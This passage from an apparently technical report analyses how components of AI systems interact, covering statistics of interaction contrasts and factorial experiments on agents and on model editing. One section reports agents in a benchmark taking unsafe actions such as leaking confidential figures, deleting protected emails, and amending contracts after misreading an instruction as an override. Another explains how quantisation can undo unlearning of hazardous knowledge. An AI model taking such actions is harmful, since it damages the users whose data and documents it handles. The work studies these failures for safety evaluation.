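Another family of methods comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. The components are the players, and the gain (in this example, a harm) is the change in the outcome from the bare system to the full one. A component's Shapley value is the change in the outcome from adding it, averaged over every possible order of adding the components.

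In the long chats, A adds 1 point if it comes first and 11 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is 6. B adds 2 points or 12, so its value is 7. The two values sum to 13 points, the full difference between 2% and 15%. But the same values also describe a system with no interaction at all:

| System | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Interaction contrast |
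|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chats | 2% | 3% | 4% | 15% | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Additive system | 2% | 8% | 9% | 15% | 6 | 7 | 0 |

A developer who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell these systems apart. In the second system, removing A from the full version lowers the failure rate by 6 points, which matches A's Shapley value. In the first, removing A lowers the rate by 11 points, and removing B afterwards lowers it by only 2 more.

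Harsanyi dividends keep the interaction separate. A component's dividend is its effect when added alone to the bare system. The dividend of a larger group is its total effect minus the dividends of all the smaller groups within it. In the long chats, the dividends are 1 for A, 2 for B and 13 − 1 − 2 = 10 for the pair. For any two components, the dividend of the pair is the interaction contrast. For three components it is

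Y(ABC) − Y(AB) − Y(AC) − Y(BC) + Y(A) + Y(B) + Y(C) − Y(none)

which measures what remains after the single effects and all the pairwise interactions.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) explain in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group, so A gets its own 1 point and half of the 10. Other divisions also sum to 13. Assigning the whole interaction to A, for example, would give values of 11 and 2. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the axioms usually used to support Shapley values do little to justify using them to explain machine learning models. They also warn that no method of division can correct for a badly chosen outcome measure. If the developer measures only short chats, for instance, the pair's dividend is zero.

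The dividend of A and B measures their interaction with all other components off, so it can be zero even if they interact strongly whenever C is on. That interaction then appears in the dividend of A, B and C. Dividends for large groups are also noisy because they combine many uncertain measurements. With 100 trials per combination and a failure rate near 50%, the random error is typically about 10 percentage points for a pair and 28 for a group of five, which requires 32 measurements.

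### How much data an interaction requires

An interaction is often harder to detect than a main effect. Suppose a developer divides N independent trials equally among the four versions, and the outcome of a single trial has the same standard deviation, σ, in every version. Each version gets N/4 trials, so its average has variance 4σ²/N. The contrast adds and subtracts the four averages, so its variance is the sum of theirs, 16σ²/N. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is the square root of that, 4σ/√N.

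The main effect of A compares the half of the trials with A to the half without it. Each half's mean has a variance of 2σ²/N, so their difference has a variance of 4σ²/N and a standard error of 2σ/√N. The standard error of the interaction contrast is twice as large. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter of the main effect's. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many trials.

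Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives this derivation along with a rule for planning experiments. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. For a pass rate near 50%, σ is 0.5. Detecting an interaction of 5 pp then requires

4 × 0.5 / √N = 0.05 / 2.8, so √N = 112 and N ≈ 12,500

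Detecting a main effect of 10 percentage points takes 784 trials, but an experiment of that size has about a 10% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction. When it does detect one, the estimate averages about 17 points, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance with so little data.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Gelman gives examples with other ratios, adapted here to two components:

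| Effect of A without B | Effect of A with B | Main effect of A | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a British brain research unit, simulates balanced experiments and finds that interactions are as easy to detect as main effects. This doesn't contradict the rule, because the simulations give all the standardised effects the same size, which corresponds to the last row of the table. The two sources agree on the mathematics but differ about which effect sizes are typical. A failure that needs both components also has the pattern in the last row, so a balanced experiment can detect that interaction as easily as either main effect, provided it includes the version with both components.

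Detecting rare failures still takes a lot of data. If a dangerous action occurs in one session out of 20,000, as in the earlier example, a developer needs about 60,000 sessions with both components for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Running the same tasks in all four versions can reduce the amount of data needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks partly cancel out. In the MRC CBU simulations, measuring the same people under every condition raised the power from about 35% to 60%, for both interactions and main effects. Logs from ordinary use increase the amount of data needed if few sessions contain both components. If each component is on in 10% of sessions, independently of the other, only 1% of sessions have both, and detecting the interaction takes nearly eight times as many sessions as in a balanced experiment.

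### What a result of "not significant" means

If the experiment with 784 trials gave an estimated contrast of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would still extend from −14 to +14 percentage points. The data would be compatible with no interaction, but also with one that more than doubles a failure rate of 10%. They would therefore not justify reporting that the components "do not interact."

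The reverse mistake is also common. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticises researchers who infer an interaction because one effect is significant and another is not. For example, A might raise the failure rate by 5 points without B and by 3 points with B, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first effect is significant, but they differ by 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is no evidence of an interaction.

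An equivalence test is designed to support a claim of additivity. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable interaction, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In the usual version, the test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval for the contrast lies within the margin. If the true contrast is zero and the pass rate is near 50%, an 80% chance of success requires about 13,700 trials for a margin of 5 pp and about 343,000 for a margin of 1 pp.

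Developers need to choose the margin based on how harmful the outcome is, because it can't be calculated statistically. They also need to choose it before they see the data, since almost any result can pass if the margin is wide enough.

Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Twenty components form 190 pairs, and if none of them interact, tests at the usual 5% level will produce nine or ten false positives on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Keeping 80% power for each pair then takes about 2.6 times as much data, or roughly 32,000 trials instead of 12,500 for an interaction of 5 pp. A developer who wants to claim that all 190 pairs are close to additive needs every pair to pass its equivalence test. If each has only an 80% chance of passing, some will probably fail by chance.

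### More trials and more environments

All these sample sizes apply to interactions under the conditions that the trials represent. They do not account for variation between environments, which resembles variation between hospitals in a medical trial. Berrington de González and Cox advise researchers to look for hospital features that explain why a treatment's effect varies. If none explain it, researchers can treat the variation as an additional source of random error, which usually makes the overall result less certain.

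The effect on precision is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer draws m environments at random from real use and runs n trials in each. If the true contrast varies between environments with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the estimated average contrast is

τ²/m + 16σ²/(mn)

More trials per environment shrink only the second term. The next table assumes that τ is 5 pp and σ is 0.5.

| Environments | Trials in each | Total trials | Standard error from trials alone | Standard error including variation between environments |
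|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 1.8 pp | 5.3 pp |
| 1 | 125,000 | 125,000 | 0.6 pp | 5.0 pp |
| 10 | 1,250 | 12,500 | 1.8 pp | 2.4 pp |
| 50 | 250 | 12,500 | 1.8 pp | 1.9 pp |

Spreading the original number of trials over ten environments cuts the error by more than half, while running ten times as many trials in one environment hardly reduces it. A developer with data from only one environment could calculate the fourth column but not the fifth. Even with a handful of environments, the estimate of τ is unreliable. In such cases, Berrington de González and Cox think it is probably wiser to list the separate results or to check how much the conclusion depends on τ.

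An interaction's average across environments may also matter less than how it differs between them. To find out whether an interaction is the same in two environments, a developer has to compare two contrasts, each based on half of the trials. The standard error of the difference is 8σ/√N, twice that of a single contrast based on all N trials. Detecting a difference of 5 pp with 80% power therefore takes about 50,000 trials when the pass rate is near 50%. An experiment that can reliably detect an interaction may be much too small to show that the interaction depends on the environment.

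### How common interactions are in engineering and software

Few developers can test everything, so it would help to know how often interactions occur. Engineers have looked for regularities in their own experiments. Li's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey also published the survey as an article in 2006. It supports the rules of thumb that relatively few of the possible effects are important, that main effects tend to be larger than interactions, and that interactions are more common between factors that have main effects of their own.

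The last of these suggests screening for main effects first, then testing pairs of the components that have them. The screening experiment has to include combinations, because two components that cause a failure only together have no effect when tested alone. In a balanced factorial experiment, each has a main effect half as large as the interaction. Cook, citing a textbook by Gelman and Hill, warns that small main effects do not rule out large interactions, so even a good screening will miss some of them.

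Software researchers have instead counted how many conditions must coincide to trigger a fault. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Bryce and colleagues add a set of network security faults. The table gives the share of faults that a tester could trigger by combining at most the stated number of conditions.

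| Software | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% |

Between about a third and five sixths of the faults needed at least two conditions, so testing one setting at a time would have missed them. Testing all pairs of settings would have caught most of these, but would still have missed 38% of the network security faults. No fault needed more than six conditions. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later work on thousands of failure reports found the same maximum. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that covering all combinations of four to six settings can provide very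 strong assurance, but doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

These counts include only faults that someone noticed and diagnosed. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls had enough information for the researchers to count the conditions, and faults that need many conditions may be the least likely to be diagnosed. Kuhn and colleagues found no clear difference between faults in released products and faults found during development in how rare the required combinations were, although they had few data sets. One might expect faults in released products to need rarer combinations, since testing should already have removed the simple ones.

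In AI systems, the counts apply most directly to the scaffold, much of which is ordinary software. Permissions, file formats and configuration options have a limited number of values and mostly behave the same way each time. A developer can reasonably start by testing all pairs of these settings, then all groups of three or more where a failure would be serious.

The counts are a much weaker guide to the behaviour of the model itself. Kuhn and colleagues limit the case for near-exhaustive testing to software whose variables have few distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. They mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events locked up critical processes. A long agent session is also a sequence of events, made mostly of free text, and the same input can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The percentages in the table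 also describe faults that already exist, not the chance that two random components will interact, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how many of the 190 pairs in a twenty-component system are dangerous.

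## Factorial experiments on agent systems

Fault counts from ordinary software are a weak guide to language models, so experiments on agents are needed to find out how instructions, tools and teammates combine. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a plan for one such experiment, notes that earlier studies varied one feature and kept the rest of the agent fixed. Three larger experiments have tested combinations, covering additions to an agent's prompt, instructions for office assistants, and ways of organising several agents into a team.

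### Five components in all 32 combinations

Liu built agents from five components, each a block of text in the prompt. For planning, Liu told the model to decide before each action what information it still needed. The tool use component let it search, look things up and submit an answer. For memory, Liu told it to keep track of the facts it had found, and for structured reasoning, Liu gave it the steps of an argument to follow. For reflection, Liu told it to consider after each result whether it was getting closer to the answer. Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and repeated some or all of them with other models.

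One benchmark was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 1, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the agent with tools alone averaged 0.233 and the agent with all five components averaged 0.177. Liu calls this cross-component interference, a term that covers every case where adding a component lowers the score. Interference can occur without an interaction, because a component that lowers the score by the same amount in every combination has an additive effect.

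Liu also reports that in every setting tested, some smaller subset matched or beat the full agent. Chance alone would usually produce this result. If all 32 combinations were equally good, one of the 31 smaller ones would have the highest score 31 times in 32. Chance can also explain the size of the gap on HotpotQA, where the score of a single combination varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Agents without tools score close to zero, so only the 16 combinations with tools could plausibly score highest. If those 16 were equally good, the highest-scoring of the other 15 would beat the full agent by about 0.07 on average. In the first run of all 32 combinations, the gap was 0.074.

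The ten-seed replication addresses this objection for one comparison. Liu had already identified tools alone as the winner, so the later seeds played no part in choosing it. Its average fell from 0.284 in the first run to 0.233 over all ten, as expected if the first score was partly luck. But it still beat the full agent by 0.056 (p = 0.023), and the gap hardly changes without the first seed (p = 0.046). Tools alone is probably better than all five components together for this model on this benchmark. The replication doesn't support the stronger claim that every addition hurts performance. Liu compared ten larger combinations with tools alone, and six scored significantly worse. The other four, including tools with memory (0.227) and tools with planning (0.222), did not.

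### Whether the five effects add up

Liu describes the effects as mainly additive, because a formula with only main effects explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores from the first run, and concludes that developers "can assess component value independently." However, a calculation from the 32 scores shows that tool use alone accounts for 86% of the variance. The other four main effects together account for about 5%, less than the 8% that the formula leaves unexplained. A developer who needs an agent that works at all must choose among the 16 combinations with tools, and main effects explain only 37% of the variance among those.

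Part of the large effect of tool use also comes from the set-up. The tool instructions include the command for submitting an answer, so an agent without them is likely to score near zero whatever its other components do. Liu acknowledges this.

The unexplained 63% among the tool-using agents is not all interaction, since much of it is probably noise. Their 16 scores have a standard deviation of 0.040, about what a single combination shows from one seed to the next. The ten-seed averages are more reliable, and they contain enough cells to calculate three interaction contrasts among agents with tools:

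| Pair of components | Contrast in the first run | Contrast over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning and reflection | +0.126 | +0.045 |
| Memory and reflection | +0.096 | +0.006 |
| Planning and structured reasoning | +0.010 | −0.023 |

With ten seeds, each contrast has a standard error of about 0.02. The interaction between memory and reflection has disappeared, and the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection is about a third of its original size, roughly two standard errors from zero. All three contrasts fell, partly because each includes the score for tools alone, which was unusually high in the first run.

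The same problem affects the components whose effect seemed to change sign. In Liu's main example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tools but raised it by 0.094 when added to planning, tools and reflection. The 0.094 gain depends on a score of 0.254 for the four-component agent, which averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds. In a similar example that can be checked completely, adding reflection to planning, tools and structured reasoning raised the score by 0.107 in the first run but lowered it by 0.011 on average over ten seeds. Liu notes that none of the 20 largest violations, 18 of which were sign changes, is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The HotpotQA data are therefore too noisy to establish either that the effects are additive or that their signs depend on the other components.

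The largest interaction in the study is among tools, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu estimates it at +0.175, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352, and calls it exploratory. Using the ten-seed averages where they exist reduces the estimate to about 0.09. If the interaction is real, it matters for the design of experiments that test only some combinations of components. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* proposes to test 16 of the 32 combinations of five extensions to a coding agent, assuming that interactions among three or more are negligible. With Liu's five components, that design could not separate this three-way interaction from an interaction between planning and memory.

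### Other tasks and larger models

The best combination was different on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Tools, structured reasoning and reflection together solved 43%, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tools alone. Removing only planning from the full agent raised its score to 42%. These figures come from one run of 100 questions, and the best combination was again picked from many. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 8 points under those conditions, but the best combination beat the full agent by 19.

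Liu argues from this result that developers can't find the best agent by adding one component at a time, because adding any single component to tools lowers the GSM8K score. This conflicts with the study's own figures, in which tools with reflection solved 33%. A developer who started with tools would add reflection, then structured reasoning, and reach the best combination.

Reflection is the clearest candidate for a component whose effect depends on the environment. Adding it to tools lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.040 over ten seeds but raised the share of solved GSM8K problems by 11 percentage points. The tools also differed between the two benchmarks, so the task may not be the only cause.

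Reflection's effect also seemed to reverse with model size. In the first run on HotpotQA, adding reflection to tools changed the score by −0.072 for the 8-billion-parameter model and by +0.072 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model had only one run, and the smaller model's figure shrank to −0.040 when the run was repeated. The main effect of reflection, averaged over the eight settings of the other components with tools on, was positive in both models, at 0.008 for the smaller and 0.023 for the larger. A developer who tested reflection only by adding it to tools would therefore see a large difference between the models that almost disappears when averaged over all eight settings.

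All eight combinations Liu tried with Claude Haiku 4.5, the most capable model in the study, scored between 0.395 and 0.398. This fits the idea that stronger models cope better with unnecessary instructions. Liu treats the trend as suggestive because the models differ in more than size and most had only one run.

### Two additions with overlapping benefits

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) tested office assistants on simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. It varied whether the assistants had skill files explaining the commands for each service, and whether they had a prompt with ten rules, five about safety and five about carrying out tasks properly. Five pairings of a model with an agent program, such as Claude Code, have results for all four combinations (neither addition, each alone, and both). The table gives the success rate on 20 ordinary tasks,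 with five attempts at each. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model and agent program | Neither | Skills only | Rules only | Both | Both, if effects added up | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 8% | 55% | 62% | 58% | 109% | −51 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% | 58% | 58% | 56% | 116% | −60 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 10% | 56% | 59% | 61% | 105% | −44 pp |
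| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0% | 22% | 26% | 39% | 48% | −9 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 2% | 26% | 27% | 41% | 51% | −10 pp |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the skills alone add 47 points to the 8% baseline success rate, and the rules alone add 54. If these effects were additive, the success rate with both would be 109%, which is impossible, so some negative interaction was inevitable. But a perfect score with both would have given a contrast of −9 points, so the 100% limit explains only 9 of the 51 points of negative interaction.

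Measuring each effect as a ratio of failure rates avoids predicting success rates above 100%. The skills cut Pro's failure rate from 92% to 45%, and the rules cut it to 38%. If each removed the same share of failures whether or not the other was present, using both would leave a failure rate of about 19%, or a success rate of about 81%. The actual success rate was 58%, so there is a large interaction on this scale too.

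A likely reason is that the two additions solve the same problem. Without either, the agents often lack the information they need to use the services, and on OpenClaw between 39% and 65% of their runs end within three steps. Either addition gets a capable model started, so the second adds little.

Li and colleagues suggest that the strongest agents had also reached a ceiling set by the difficulty of the tasks. With both additions, the top five models on OpenClaw each succeeded on 53% to 63% of attempts. One of the best agents never completed 16 of the full set of 44 tasks, but there were only two tasks that no agent in the study ever completed. A better combination of model and instructions could therefore exceed this ceiling, and the interaction might then look different.

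Li and colleagues describe the effects on Flash-Lite, a weaker model, as approximately additive because the interaction was not significant. With only 20 tasks, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the effects are additive. The ratio calculation is better evidence, since it predicts 42% on OpenClaw, close to the actual 39%. Flash-Lite's score was also far below any ceiling. A developer who measured the two additions on Flash-Lite and expected them to combine the same way on Pro would greatly overestimate the benefit of using both.

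Floor effects can hide interactions just as ceiling effects can. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports an experiment with all eight combinations of three mechanisms in a tool-using agent. Every version without name binding, one of the three mechanisms, scored 0%. Those four versions therefore give no information about how the other two mechanisms interact, and the researchers leave that question open. When planning such an experiment, it helps to choose tasks on which the worst version sometimes succeeds and the best sometimes fails.

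### Unsafe actions in the same experiment

The other 24 tasks in ClawsBench tempt the agent to do something harmful, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider or deleting protected emails. The table gives the share of runs with an unsafe action.

| Model and agent program | Neither | Skills only | Rules only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 0% | 48% | 13% | 33% | −27.5 pp |
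| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 1% | 21% | 15% | 13% | −21.9 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 4% | 18% | 14% | 10% | −18 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0% | 18% | 17% | 23% | −12 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% | 9% | 15% | 13% | −11 pp |

All five contrasts are negative, but only those in the top two rows are statistically significant after correction. In the top three rows, the rules raise the rate of unsafe actions when added to the bare agent and lower it when the agent already has the skills. If these reversals are real, measuring the rate on a different scale can't remove them. A developer who tested the five-rule safety prompt only on the bare agent would have concluded that the prompt made the agent more dangerous.

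This is because the bare agent can't operate the services, so its unsafe rate is near zero. Anything that makes it more capable also gives it more chances to cause harm. Once the skills have made it capable, the rules can restrain it. The negative contrasts therefore don't mean the combination is safe. Flash-Lite on Gemini CLI took unsafe actions in a third of its runs with both the skills and the rules, and in none without either.

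The largest of these contrasts may overstate how much the rules help. Li and colleagues wrote the rules after studying 1,200 runs of Flash-Lite on Gemini CLI with the skills on and the rules off, using 40 of the same 44 tasks. They then measured the rules' effect in that same setup. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Claude Code is a fairer test, although it uses the same tasks. In one task, a legal document included an instruction not to amend any contracts until the client had been notified. The agent noticed this instruction but classified it as an attempt to override its own instructions. One of the safety rules required it to ignore such attempts, so it changed all five contracts.

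### One agent or a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step merges their results. A centralized team has an orchestrator agent that divides up the work and checks it. In a decentralized team, the agents debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The latest version covers 260 configurations, which combine these five arrangements with nine models and six benchmarks (two of the benchmarks have only eight models). All arrangements had the same tools and a comparable computing budget.

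The effect of a team depended heavily on the task. On Finance Agent, a set of questions for financial analysts, a centralized team raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points (80.8% in relative terms). On PlanCraft, which requires crafting objects in Minecraft, an independent team lowered the average from 56.8% to 17.0%, a loss of 40 points (70.0% in relative terms).

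Kim and colleagues read through the records of both benchmarks to find out why. A financial question about a merger splits into regulation, company filings and the effect on operations, and separate agents can research these at the same time. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order. The team of agents had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although a single agent could have done both. The team used up its budget on messages.

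The four teams also form an approximate two-by-two experiment, because they differ in whether they have an orchestrator and whether the agents talk to each other. Kim and colleagues don't present interaction contrasts for this, but their averages allow the calculation for four benchmarks. (Workbench consists of office tasks and SWE-bench Verified of real software bugs. Some of the inputs are rounded.)

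| Benchmark | Neither | Orchestrator only | Discussion only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 55% | 63% | 61% | 60% | −9 pp |
| PlanCraft | 17% | 28% | 33% | 35% | −10 pp |
| Workbench | 56% | 62% | 66% | 62% | −10 pp |
| SWE-bench Verified | 44% | 51% | 49% | 51% | −5 pp |

The interaction is negative on all four benchmarks and nearly the same size on three of them. The SWE-bench figure comes from only 20 tasks and is compatible with the others. Teams did far better than a single agent on Finance Agent and far worse on PlanCraft, so this is some of the best evidence in these experiments that an interaction can stay stable while the overall benefit of a system reverses. However, discussion is more restricted in hybrid teams than in decentralized ones, so the component is not identical in both columns. The fixed budget may also produce some of the interaction,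 because the orchestrator and the debate both draw on it.

### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several features of the team. To test it, they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the configurations and predicted the rest. R² was 0.373, so the squared errors were about 37% smaller than if they had always guessed the average. Nine interaction terms contributed little. Removing them lowered R² to 0.358, a tiny change compared with the variation between test rounds (a standard deviation of 0.170), and improved the formula on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

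Yet the study reports that the same approach picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing. The predicted ranking can be right even when the predicted scores are wrong, because an error shared by all the arrangements leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the formula predicts 60% for a single agent and 70% for a team, but the tasks are harder than expected and the true rates are 35% and 40%. The predictions are too high by 25 and 30 points, and the predicted benefit of the team is twice the real one, but the team is still the right choice. It would be the wrong choice only if the formula overestimated the team by at least 10 points more than it overestimated the single agent.

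This helps someone choose between designs, but it is much less useful to someone who must keep dangerous actions below 1% of sessions, because the safest of five designs may still exceed that limit.

The 87% is also a narrower result than it may appear. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (January 2026), Kim and Liu described an earlier version with 180 configurations and wrote that the formula found the best arrangement for 87% of "unseen tasks." The latest version specifies that the held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest. A simple baseline for comparison would be to choose the arrangement that worked best for other models on the same benchmark.

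The ranking of the five arrangements can change substantially between benchmarks. A single agent came last on Finance Agent and first on PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89 across domains, but their average scores for these two benchmarks give a correlation of −0.4.

The formula also misranked the arrangements for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on a web-browsing benchmark that was already part of the study. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but the hybrid team was best for none of them and scored 6 to 9 points below the best arrangement. The predicted success rates were fairly close, with an average error of 7.7 points, but the ranking was wrong because the predicted differences between arrangements were often no larger than the errors.

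The study's most robust finding is that teams stopped helping, or did harm, once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Chance may exaggerate this pattern, because a single agent that scores well on 20 tasks partly through luck will tend to outscore an equally good team. But the three newer models fit the pattern too. Their single agents scored 45%, 36% and 34%, while their best teams all scored between 48% and 50%, so the model with the strongest single agent gained least from using a team.

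### What the benchmarks leave open about deployment

Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) that every agent score depends on the surrounding software, the environment and the budget. Holding these fixed makes a comparison fair but doesn't show whether the result would hold if they changed. To find out, they say, researchers need to declare a set of changed conditions in advance and test the same system under each.

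Kim and colleagues used six benchmarks, while Liu used only two and Li and colleagues used one set of simulated services. Even six are too few to predict closely how a design change will affect a new kind of task. Replacing a single agent with a centralized team changed the average success rate on the six benchmarks by +28, −29, −1, 0, −2 and −7 points. The mean is about −2 points and the standard deviation is 18. Even if the six benchmarks were a random sample of the work that agents do, a 95% prediction range for the next kind of task would run from about −52 to +49 points. More attempts at the same tasks would hardly narrow that range.

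The tests are also simpler than daily use in ways that could affect how components combine. Liu's agents had at most four reasoning steps, which leaves little use for planning or memory. A memory component that doesn't help over four steps might be essential over four hundred, or it might accumulate errors that reflection would repeat. In ClawsBench, the agent works alone from a single request, while a real assistant receives corrections and new requests as it works. The simulated services also omit delays, usage limits and other people editing the same files.

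Small changes in prompt wording also add uncertainty. When Liu rewrote the prompts in three styles with the same meaning, tools alone beat the full agent in every style, but the margins were 3%, 20% and 13%. The rankings of six combinations were only weakly to moderately correlated between styles (0.14 to 0.49). Some of that disagreement is surely noise, but developers revise their prompts often, and based on this experiment they have little reason to expect a detailed ranking to stay the same after a revision.

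There is even less evidence about safety. Liu and Kim and colleagues measured how well agents did their tasks, so their results don't show which combinations cause harm. Li and colleagues measured harm, but on tasks they designed to provoke it, and they caution that the rates could differ in ordinary work. They also ran each condition only about 120 times on those tasks, too few to catch rare failures.

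## Experiments on interventions and parts inside one model

The prompts and skill files in the agent experiments were text, which a developer can remove. Other interventions alter the model's weights or internal activity. Each change to the weights builds on earlier ones, so the combined effect of two changes can depend on their order.

### Editing, unlearning and compression

Kolbeinsson and colleagues were the first to study such sequences systematically. They tested 417 combinations of knowledge editing (correcting facts), unlearning (removing knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity) and compression, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They compressed models by either pruning (setting some weights to zero) or quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits).

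The study introduces two measures. Both start from a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of edited facts that the model gets right. For a single strength of each intervention, they are

order-free error = 1 − max[Y(A then B), Y(B then A)]

order sensitivity = |Y(A then B) − Y(B then A)|

Order-free error is the shortfall from a perfect score when two interventions are applied in the better order, and order sensitivity is the gap between the scores in the two orders. The study's formula for order-free error has a minimum where its text describes a maximum, but only the maximum fits the results. When edits made by fine-tuning are combined with a quantisation method called GPTQ, the error is 0.21 and the sensitivity is 0.36. With the maximum, 79% of edits succeed in the better order and 43% in the worse one. With the minimum, the better order would have an impossible success rate of 115%.

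Neither order-free error nor order sensitivity is the interaction contrast. Order-free error counts every failure, including edits that would have failed without compression. Order sensitivity is more closely related, because it equals the difference between two contrasts, one for each order, that differ only in Y(both). It can be zero even when the interaction is large, if both orders do the same damage.

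The next table shows some of the study's results, converted into success rates, for 4-bit quantisation or 25% pruning. LoRA and MEMIT are editing methods, Wanda is a pruning method, and AWQ is another quantisation method. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Editing and compression | Edits correct, better order | Edits correct, worse order | MMLU, better order | MMLU, worse order |
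|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA and AWQ | 100% | 92% | 59% | 59% |
| LoRA and GPTQ | 58% | 21% | 58% | 57% |
| MEMIT and AWQ | 93% | 92% | 59% | 58% |
| MEMIT and GPTQ | 84% | 81% | 59% | 58% |
| MEMIT and Wanda | 95% | 71% | 59% | 59% |

LoRA loses far more than MEMIT when a developer switches from AWQ to GPTQ, so neither the editing method nor the compression method alone determines the damage. Heavier compression increases the damage, and losses from quantisation are steepest between 4 and 2 bits. The best order depends on the compression method. Kolbeinsson and colleagues generally got better results when they pruned or applied AWQ before editing, but with GPTQ it was better to edit first.

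MMLU scores reflect almost none of the lost edits. Each experiment edited batches of 50 facts, while MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model can lose most of its edits without getting any more MMLU questions wrong.

MMLU also misses interactions between unlearning and compression. The study tested unlearning with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. One method, gradient difference, trains the model to forget some text while preserving its answers on other text. Combining it with Wanda gave a WMDP score of 35% in one order and 52% in the other, while MMLU differed by only one point. Unlearning first and compressing afterwards worked better in most cases.

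Some combinations worked well. For example, RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic, hardly affected edits, whether it was applied before or after them. When the unlearning method was gradient difference, edits made by fine-tuning succeeded 99% of the time in one order and 32% in the other. The general patterns held on two other models of similar size, except that results varied when editing was combined with compression.

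### Why quantisation can undo unlearning

Rounding explains part of the conflict between unlearning and compression. *QUAIL* (2026) describes how quantisation divides the range of possible weights into equal intervals and gives every weight in an interval the same value. If unlearning moves a weight by less than the width of an interval, rounding often gives it the same value it would have had without unlearning.

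Suppose that weights run from −0.2 to 0.2 and that unlearning shifts each one by 0.001. Quantising to 8 bits divides the range into 256 intervals about 0.0016 wide, so a weight at a random position has a 64% chance of crossing into the next interval. Quantising to 4 bits gives 16 intervals 0.025 wide, and the chance falls to 4%. The 4-bit model is therefore nearly identical to a 4-bit model that never went through unlearning.

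Experiments fit this account. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that most unlearning methods on Llama 2 7B got much worse results when the model was quantized to 4 bits, but stayed close to their original results at 8 bits. A developer who checked only the 8-bit version would have good reason to think that unlearning and quantization were compatible.

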